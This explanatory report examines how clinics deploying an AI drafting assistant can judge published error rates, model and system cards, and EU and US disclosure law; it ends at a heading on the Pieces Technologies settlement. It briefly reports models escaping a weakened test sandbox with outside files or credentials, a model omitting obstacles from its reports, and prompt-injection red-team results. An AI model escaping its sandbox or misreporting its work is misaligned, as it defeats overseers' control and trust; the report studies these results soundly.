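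Deployers could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting errors in 50 drafts and blocking the portal from sending them. If reviewers caught 35, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. *CardioBench* (2026), a test built from real heart patients' cases, similarly recommends that future studies measure how many errors clinicians intercept and how readily they defer to the software.

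A random sample will contain few of the riskiest messages. If 15% of messages concern medicines, only about 45 of the 300 drafts will be about them. The clinics could instead check 150 drafts about medicines and 150 others. If they found five errors in the first group and one in the second, the error rates would be 3.3% and 0.7%. Weighted by each group's share of messages, the overall rate would be 1.1%. The clinics would also know to assign a second reviewer to drafts about medicines.

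### Are general rates any use?

One developer told Hardy and colleagues in an interview that to find the best model for a task, "you basically just need to test it for that task." In *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise consider it nearly impossible to say which model is better without knowing what it will be used for.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of a general index kept by the research group Epoch AI. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found Astra 17 percentage points behind Fable on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither model met the standard Epoch expects of employees. OpenAI reports that Astra is well ahead of Fable on the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA. A research group and a law firm could therefore reasonably choose different models, and the general index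 would not have helped either of them choose between these two.

Local testing takes a lot of work, though, which is the best reason to keep using general results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, the clinics would need to check about 2,300 drafts from each model. With ten candidates, that is 23,000 drafts, more than two months' traffic. A general test can narrow the ten models to two or three with less work if its conditions resemble the clinics' own and the gaps between models are large.

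A deployer should shortlist more than one model. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 led on investment banking tasks with 27.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash led on legal tasks with 25.9%. Newer models have since scored higher, and with only 160 tasks in each field the leads may have been due to chance, but a deployer who kept only the overall winner could have excluded the best model for its field.

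General results also help deployers spot regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. An engineer in Hardy and colleagues' study compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health. If a new version scores lower, the clinics have a reason to rerun their own test before switching to it. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often omits obstacles also came from general tests, and could lead the clinics to add a warning about unopened records.

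These uses all depend on comparisons, so they don't justify putting a published rate into the cost formula as though it were the clinics' own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a local result that changed a decision. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step. The same model averaged 65% on the rest of the work, and Epoch would have rejected or revised its output on all of those tasks.

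### The accuracy paradox

Under the cost formula, a more accurate model is guaranteed to be safer only if the catch rate stays the same. Li and colleagues argue that as a system becomes more accurate, its users may become falsely certain of its answers and stop checking them, which they call the accuracy paradox. They mainly criticize regulation that treats accuracy as the chief remedy for hallucination, but their argument applies equally to a deployer choosing a model.

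If an upgrade halves the assistant's error rate to 1% and clinicians still catch 70% of the faulty replies, only 30 would go out each month. If the clinicians relax and catch 40%, 60 would go out, as many as before the upgrade. If they catch a third, 67 would go out, leaving patients slightly worse off than before.

Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how far checking declines. They don't oppose improving accuracy. A fall from 70% to 40% would be steep but not absurd, given how readily the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation trusted the drafts. A clinician who sees one bad draft in 100 also has less reason to stay alert than one who sees one in 50.

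The clinics could tell their staff to expect about 100 faulty drafts this month. This is equivalent to "99% accurate" but gives staff more reason to keep reading the drafts. The clinics could also repeat the planted-error test after each upgrade. For this upgrade, they would need to know whether the catch rate had fallen below 40%.

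## How are the results documented, and what is left out?

A deployer looking for a developer's evidence on rare failures will usually start with a model card or a system card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, explaining what the model was for, how it was tested, and how its results varied between groups of people and conditions of use. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares model cards to nutrition labels on food. The article also argues that, because of competition, the leading developers now use them mainly to report safety tests and reveal little about how they built the model.

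### From a label to 319 pages

Cards have become much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long (Willison, 2026).

The clinics could use about 20 of those pages. Anthropic's contents list shows eight pages on prompt injection, eleven on honesty and hallucination, and two on healthcare benchmarks, compared with 34 for the assessment of the model's welfare.

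A long card can still help customers who never read it. Jonathon Ready, whom Willison cites, read the Fable 5 card and pointed out a measure that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival models. Ready warned in his headline that users would never know when this was happening. Two days after publication, Anthropic updated the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an older Opus model. Anthropic's own apps show users which model answered. The API does not switch models by default, so a deployer has to find out what its software will do when a safeguard blocks a request.

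Google documents Argon in a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report, by thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that its cards are meant to give essential information, including known limitations. But Argon's card lists only limitations the clinics could have guessed: the general ones of such models, "such as hallucinations", and occasional slowness and timeouts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has far more detail, but much of it concerns other dangers. Its chapter on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control starts on page 13 and continues past page 90.

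A card is also of little use to a buyer if it is published after the model is released. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, in apparent breach of promises to governments. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, now dates that card 27 June 2025. The index has a single column for "published or updated", so a buyer can't tell from it when the card first appeared or how many times Google has changed the card.

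### Other places to look

Developers publish shorter notices between cards. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most traffic runs there, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is reasonable, but a buyer who reads the two sets of results together may assume that a single configuration achieved both, although none went through both sets of tests.

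Software suppliers often keep a portal where business customers can get security certificates and audit reports, sometimes after signing a confidentiality agreement. Those audits usually examine how the company protects data, so a clean audit doesn't show whether the system invents doses. A developer can also give large customers confidential test results, and EU law requires some documentation that isn't public. The clinics should ask for the test results and the documentation, but they can't check whether a bigger customer received more.

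Outside testers are another source, but they don't necessarily test the model that customers get. thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That version suits a test of how dangerous the model could be, but is less suitable for establishing how reliably the released model follows instructions. Outside testing also concentrates on the most serious risks. The Fable 5 contents list has separate entries for outside work on cyberattacks, safeguards and alignment, but none of the six headings under honesty and hallucination names an outside tester.

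In August 2025, two competitors, OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic, published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Such an exchange gives customers results for both developers' models on the same tests, which separate cards rarely provide.

Many buyers will read somebody else's summary of a card. Digital Applied (2026) summarized the Fable 5 card for engineering teams. Its summary panel gives a 0.41% success rate for prompt injection in coding, along with the page number and the 200 attempts allowed per scenario, but omits whether the safeguards were on. Injection probes cut the success rate by more than three quarters in one of Anthropic's later tests of Fable 5.1, so whether safeguards are on could matter more than the choice of model.

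### Documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared

The level of detail varies within a single card. The table covers one test of each kind from the OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Detail | Hallucination: conversations with reported errors | Red teaming: Gray Swan injections | Controllability: workplace tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any factual error in the reply; repetition of the reported error | Hidden instructions lead to harmful actions of stated kinds | Unintended outcomes in seven categories |
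| Sample size | Not given | 1,810 attacks | Not given |
| Settings | Results at several reasoning levels | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | With and without a confirmation policy |
| Safeguards | Not stated | On | Confirmation policy stated; others unclear |
| Uncertainty | None in the text | None in the text | None |
| Outside checking | None reported | Gray Swan | None reported for this test |

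OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, so it could presumably do the same elsewhere. It advises against comparing new scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. It has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum.

Anthropic documents prompt injection more fully. Its September card for Fable 5.1 gives the number of scenarios and attempts, results by attempt and by scenario, and the effect of the safeguards. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic promises to mark whether each test used Fable, which has extra safeguards, or Mythos, the same model without them. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results come from the final version.

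Anthropic has released a sample size for the controllability tests of its newest model, so readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If the scenarios were independent, the margin of error on the 3.1% would be about 0.8 percentage points. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could therefore easily be chance, while the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is far too large for that.

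Google's summaries are less informative. According to thezvi, the Argon card reports the red-team result as the model having "satisfied required launch thresholds", and the safety report's summary states that Argon resisted prompt injections "in most test scenarios". The summary also states that hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds, which doesn't help estimate how many drafts will be wrong. Fuller results come later in the report, but thezvi often could not tell what the scores meant.

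Some models come with even less documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash, for details of training data, hardware and software. Creative Collaboration's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026) reports that Google would not give a rate. A buyer could turn to outside tests of the earlier model. Vice reports that Gemini 3 Flash made up an answer in 91% of the cases where, by Artificial Analysis' measure, it did not know one. It also had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. But the newer model may guess more or less often, and neither result comes from work with supplied documents.

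Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is the Hugging Face page for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The page has the model's licence, commands for running it, and links to a launch post and a technical report. A deployer has to follow those links to compare it with the longer cards. A deployer that runs Gemma on its own machines can repeat any public test with its own settings and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It also has to add its own safeguards, which no developer's card can describe.

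### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's figures

OpenAI published a blog post announcing GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and put it back within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several results had changed in the new version.

| Result in the launch post | First archived copy | Later that day | 4 September |
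|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's hallucination rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first set of figures and 79% lower in the second. Other changes helped Astra's competitors. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points on HealthBench Professional and Claude Opus 5 gained 1.9, and the ExploitBench change doubled the score of OpenAI's older model. OpenAI was considering reversing the ExploitBench change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The pattern is at least as consistent with a rushed launch as with an attempt to make Astra look better.

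OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Noise of that size could explain the HealthBench changes. It is a less reassuring explanation for a hallucination rate of 4.2%, because an error of two points would be about half the result.

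Outsiders also can't check the explanation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the internal hallucination benchmark. "It doesn't even include the number of test items," they said. If there were 200 items, 4.2% would be about eight wrong answers and 2% would be four, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. With 5,000 items, the counts would be 210 and 100, and the difference would have to come from a change in the model, the settings or the grading.

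Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. Forlini found no proof that OpenAI had done this. However, according to a note in the post, scores are the maximum at any effort level, so one column can mix several configurations. The software around the model can affect scores even more. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning tasks, the Arc Prize Foundation measured Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set.

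Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal because the model version, configuration and grading often change in the days before a launch. But Chen wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. Forlini could establish the sequence only because an internet archive had saved the post several times that afternoon.

The system card has a change log, to which OpenAI added six entries between 9 and 29 September. In one, OpenAI explains why it corrected Astra's HealthBench results, which is the kind of note Chen asked for. In another, it says that to reduce confusion it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded. None of the six entries concerns hallucination, so the log gives no sign that OpenAI added the missing number of test items.

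### Scoring transparency

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models try to measure how much developers disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, on topics from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, but some of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the addition of new companies.

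In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, one indicator is whether the developer discloses how it pays for its main sources of licensed data. Google replied that it does not disclose this and scored zero. It could have earned the point by describing the payment terms or by stating that its contracts forbid it to reveal them. The index therefore gives developers credit for stating clearly what they can't publish, as well as for publishing information. That seems reasonable, but it means a high score doesn't guarantee that the details a customer needs are public. The clinics also can't tell from the total score whether the sample size is missing from a hallucination test.

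Under STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in 2025 for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers should explain how each test relates to the threat, how many items it has and how testers scored them. They should also report the model version and safeguards, the uncertainty of the result, how people perform on the same tasks, and what result would have changed their conclusion.

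The last requirement transfers best to the clinics, since a test that could not have changed a decision is of little use to them either. It also addresses thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's biological tests for Mythos 5.2. The scores rose, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next threshold, and thezvi asks how high the scores would have had to go for it to conclude otherwise. STREAM would need adapting for ordinary products, where the important comparison is often with the replies clinicians write unaided.

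### A record for one result

Developers could close most of these gaps by publishing a single page with every important result. The record below is for the model behind the clinics' assistant, and its developer, test and numbers are invented.

| Entry | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Version | The dated September 2026 version, as supplied through the API, without further training |
| Definition | Share of drafts with at least one false or unsupported statement, or omission, that could affect a patient's care. Refusals stay in the total and do not count as errors |
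| Data | Invented patient messages in English, each with a fictional medical record. Nurses wrote them, and the developer kept them out of training. 30% concern medicines |
| Sample | 1,500 messages, one draft for each |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort; record supplied; web search off; developer's standard filters on; no human correction |
| Result | 18 faulty drafts, or 1.2%. The model declined to answer another 45 messages |
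| 95% interval | 0.8% to 1.9% |
| Known failures | 11 of the 18 errors concerned doses, mostly where the record contained two medication lists. Not tested: scanned letters, other languages, hidden instructions |
| Tester | The developer ran the test. Two outside clinicians read every draft, and a third settled disagreements |
| Date | Tested 5–16 October 2026; published 2 November |
| What triggers an update | A new version, a change to the default settings or filters, an error in the test, or a customer's report of a new kind of serious failure. The old figure stays visible, with the reason for the change |

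The clinics found errors in six of the 300 drafts they checked, or 2%. Because they know the developer's sample size, they can tell that the difference between 2% and 1.2% could be due to chance, so they have no reason yet to suspect their own instructions or records. They can also act on the known failures by having the assistant flag any record with two medication lists. The "one in 100,000" figure that Pieces Technologies advertised would give the clinics a result but leave them guessing about most of the other details.

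The date of a result matters because the figure can change. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis of 15% for Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis later gave figures of 4% and 50%. A revised test, different settings or updated models could account for the change. A buyer who saw an undated 15% in a sales presentation would not know to ask about the change.

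For a red-team result, the developer would describe the attackers, their access and the number of attempts instead of the data, without publishing attacks that still work. For a controllability result, the settings would have to include the tools and permissions the model had.

Filling in the record takes little work compared with running the test. If the two clinicians each spent three minutes on every draft, reading all 1,500 would take 150 hours in total, and the other entries are facts the developer already has. Selection is the harder problem, because a developer could complete the record honestly for its most flattering test and publish nothing about the rest. thezvi noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always did better. Developers could make selective reporting harder for themselves by naming their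 tests and comparison models before they have the results, and by repeating the same tests at the next release even after most models pass them.

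## What must developers tell deployers by law?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the main American disclosure laws require a developer to publish a record like that one. The AI Act comes closest, because it entitles companies that build on a model to documentation about its limitations. The American laws mostly require developers to give safety information to the public or a regulator, and most of that information concerns catastrophes rather than errors such as a wrong dose in a draft.

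### What the AI Act gives downstream providers

The Act calls the developer the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model". A model usually qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That covers nearly any model the clinics might consider. The clinics could train the model further on their own data without taking over the developer's duties, unless they used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

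The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers to give downstream providers documentation that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enables them to meet their own duties under the Act, and contains at least the items in Annex XII. Developers must also give it to companies that only intend to build on the model, so the clinics can read it before they commit. The Commission expects developers to supply it without being asked.

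Developers may still protect trade secrets. The documentation duty doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence whose trained parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the clinics downloaded a smaller open model, its developer might owe them no documentation.

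A deployer that doesn't build its own AI system has no right to the documentation under Article 53. If the clinics had bought a finished assistant from their records software vendor, the vendor would receive the documentation, but Article 53 would not require the vendor to pass it on.

### Annex XII and the Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* has eleven items. Developers can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form breaks the items into fields and marks which go to downstream providers.

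| Annex XII item | What the form gives downstream providers |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | Intended or restricted uses, in about 200 words; suitable or unsuitable systems, in up to 300 |
| Acceptable use policies | A link or a copy |
| Release date and distribution | First release, EU release and ways to get access |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | Required hardware |
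| Relevant software versions | Required software |
| Architecture and number of parameters | About 20 words on architecture; a size range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Text, images, audio or video |
| Licence | Type of licence; any extra material on offer, such as evaluation code |
| Technical means of integration | About 100 words on instructions, infrastructure and tools |
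| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | A limit for each type |
| Training, testing and validation data | Type, origin and methods of cleaning |

The form also includes the names of the developer, the model and any earlier model it derives from. It has no field for test results. The closest is the last row, from which the clinics could learn that the testing data came from the web and how the developer cleaned it, but not how the model scored.

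Only the authorities receive some of the fields that would help the clinics. These include the subjects, languages and regions in the data, which might show whether the developer had tested the model on medical text, and the developer's efforts to detect bias. A developer could complete every field meant for the clinics and rule out medical diagnosis under "intended uses" without saying how often the model invents a dose.

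### Does a "good understanding" include known error rates?

Article 53 joins its two requirements with "and", so completing the Annex XII list doesn't by itself meet the first. The annex introduces its items with "at least", and the European Commission's text of Recital 101 also describes the annexes' contents as a minimum. If the developer knows that its model confuses doses whenever a record contains two medication lists, the clinics can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing this too.

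A developer could reasonably argue that it does not have to give downstream providers its evaluation results. Article 53 expressly includes "the results of its evaluation" in the documentation for the authorities, but the next paragraph omits them from the documentation for downstream providers, presumably on purpose. The Commission's FAQ also describes the downstream documents as covering tasks, technical specifications, integration and data, without mentioning results. The developer could also argue that a sentence such as "the model may state false information" is enough to disclose the limitation without a number.

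The omission suggests that developers needn't hand over their whole evaluation file, but it is much weaker support for withholding a serious weakness they know about. The sentence about false information is true of every language model, so it doesn't help the clinics choose one or decide what to check. An error in one draft out of 50 calls for different safeguards from an error in one out of 20,000. The duty is probably better read as covering specific, serious weaknesses that affect the product, including a known error rate when words alone would leave the downstream provider unable to judge the danger. On this reading, the developer would not have to run a new test for the clinics. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

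AGORA's unofficial copy of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a commitment to answer downstream providers' requests for additional information that is necessary for a good understanding of the model as it bears on their product. Developers who sign the Code promise to reply within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

The clinics have the best chance of getting an answer if they ask for something narrow. They could ask how often the model gave a wrong dose when a record contained two medication lists, how many drafts the developer tested, and at what settings. The developer could claim trade secrecy, but that claim is weaker for a count of errors than for a training method. A bad error rate is still commercially sensitive, though. The developer could not rely on a completed form alone, because under the Code, following it is not conclusive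 evidence of compliance. Signatories must also update the documentation and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release, which would help the clinics establish later what the developer had disclosed about the version they used.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 53, but it has made no promise about the 14 days.

### What the AI Office can obtain

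The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, has far better access to this information than deployers do. On request, a developer must give it technical documentation that covers the testing process and the evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed account of the evaluation strategy, including results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations, and, where applicable, a description of the developer's red teaming.

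The Model Documentation Form has no field for evaluation results, not even one intended for the AI Office. The Code covers the extra Annex XI items in a separate chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer of a smaller model who relies on the form would therefore have nowhere to enter the results that Article 53 mentions.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations, including adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among these risks. A red-team report on them may not cover smaller ones, such as a forged letter from another practice.

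The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, so the clinics can't get a copy just by asking. National authorities can obtain some of it through the AI Office when they assess a high-risk system that one company built on another's model. An inspector could therefore know more about the model inside the clinics' assistant than the clinics do.

### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

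The Act sets stricter requirements for finished systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the supplier to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Under the Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must also state the robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect them. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, measures for human oversight, and maintenance, including software updates.

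These duties cover hallucination and red-teaming results fairly directly, because a hallucination rate could serve as an accuracy metric and resistance to prompt injection is part of cybersecurity. For controllability, they mainly require a description of how people can oversee the system rather than a measured rate of unauthorised actions.

Suppliers have a good deal of freedom over which figures they report, because the Act doesn't fix a metric and neither article mentions sample sizes or confidence intervals. A supplier could declare the rate of errors per claim, which is usually much lower than the rate per reply. But Article 13 requires the information to be "complete, correct and clear", and a supplier that gave only the lower figure might struggle to meet that standard.

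None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The clinics' assistant may never fall under them. The examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include scoring exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, but not drafting replies for a clinician to approve. That could change if the assistant began to sort emergency patients by urgency, or if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. In the second case, the later date would apply.

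Even then, the clinics would have to write the instructions for use themselves, because they built the system, and they would need information from the developer to do so. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems, including models, to set out the necessary information and technical help in a written agreement. The clinics could use that agreement to secure test results and notice of updates, but they would still have to negotiate the details with a much larger company.

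During the Omnibus talks, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. This was a negotiating position, so the clinics' lawyers would have to rely on the article's final legal wording.

### Enforcement since August 2026

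The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order corrective steps and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, so it is unlikely to begin with a fine.

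Downstream providers can complain to the European Commission through a separate channel. They must explain why they qualify and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The clinics could attach their unanswered request about dose errors and the faulty drafts from their own tests. Complainants can't be anonymous, which may deter a customer that depends on the developer, although the Commission promises confidentiality.

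According to Mondaq, a complaint doesn't decide liability or impose a penalty, but it can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. A complaint won't compensate the clinics for their losses. An injured patient would have to seek compensation another way, for example under the EU's new product liability directive.

The AI Office seems to have sent its first formal information requests before 29 August 2026, the date Mondaq gives. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been contacted.

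One set of requests concerned safety and the other copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received safety requests and about 20 had received copyright requests, and confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

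Better access for outside evaluators could eventually produce better evidence for deployers. But a developer could answer all of those safety questions well and still give the clinics nothing beyond the eleven items in Annex XII.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that releases one must publish a report with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card.

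The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. So the public gets some red-team and controllability results, but only about extreme events. One unapproved reply sent by an assistant would fall far below the threshold, and the law does not cover hallucination rates.

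Developers must give California's Office of Emergency Services more information than they must give the public. They must report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Deployers have no special right to see these reports or summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report each safety incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred. The information again goes to the public and a regulator, in this case a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

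Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, instead made deployers the main recipients of developers' disclosures. The bill covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care. As enacted, it required developers to describe to deployers each system's known limitations, its foreseeable harmful uses and how they had evaluated its performance. Developers also had to publish a summary of their systems, and to notify the attorney general and known deployers of any discrimination they discovered.

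That text would have required developers to tell deployers more than SB 53 does, but it mainly targeted discrimination and did not mention hallucination, red-teaming or controllability results. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to narrow it. A deployer in Colorado should check which version now applies before relying on any of these duties.

### Federal purchasing and health software

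The US government obtains information about language models as a customer, on terms set by a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-26-04. At a minimum, an agency buying a model must obtain the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad output. It can ask for more, including evaluation results. Under the memorandum, models should also answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, but there is no maximum hallucination rate.

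The recipient here is a deployer because the agency will use the model itself. Private clinics gain no rights from the memorandum, but they could copy its terms into their own contracts if the developer agreed.

Health software has had a more specific rule since January 2025. Under the HTI-1 regulation, makers of federally certified records software must let users see information about any predictive decision-support tool they supply with it, including its intended use, known risks, performance measures and update plans. A maker that lacks some of the outside validation data can say so.

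The rule could give clinicians an accuracy figure, although a tool that only drafts messages may not count as decision support. The rule binds the maker of the records software, not the developer of the language model inside it, and it doesn't cover an assistant the clinics built themselves. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software makers.

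No general federal statute requires developers to give deployers their test results. The RISE Act, a proposal in Congress, would encourage disclosure by offering developers some protection from lawsuits.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

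An auditor with good access could check many of the things a deployer can't, such as whether a published rate came from the model that customers receive. But the two deadlines are for hiring auditors and setting standards, not for giving customers the auditors' findings. An audit of internal controls could also find no problems without measuring hallucination at all.

### Who must receive which results

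| Jurisdiction and rule | Recipient | Hallucination | Red teaming | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53(1)(b), in force | Downstream provider | Not listed; serious known weaknesses arguably covered | Same | Same |
| EU, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, in force | AI Office, on request | Yes, if part of the developer's evaluation | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Yes, if part of the evaluation |
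| EU, Articles 13 and 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Accuracy, with a metric the supplier chooses | Robustness and cybersecurity | Oversight measures, but no set measurement |
| California, SB 53, in force | Public; state emergency office | No | Catastrophic risks only | Catastrophic risks only |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public; state regulator | No | No general duty; safety framework and incidents | No general duty; safety framework and incidents |
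| Colorado, SB 24-205, as enacted in 2024 | Deployer; also public and attorney general | Not named; performance evaluation and limitations | Not named | Not named |
| US, memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agency as buyer | Only if in the card or requested | Only if in the card or requested | Only if in the card or requested |
| US, HTI-1 health software rule; removal proposed | Users of certified records software | Performance measures for decision-support tools | No | No |
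| US, White House accord, voluntary | Outside auditor | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

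## What happens when a published error rate is misleading?

Most of these laws don't require a developer to publish an error rate. If a developer does quote one to customers, a regulator can ask whether it is misleading, and a customer who relied on it may be able to sue. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General dealt with a dispute of this kind involving Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes.

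### The Pieces Technologies settlement

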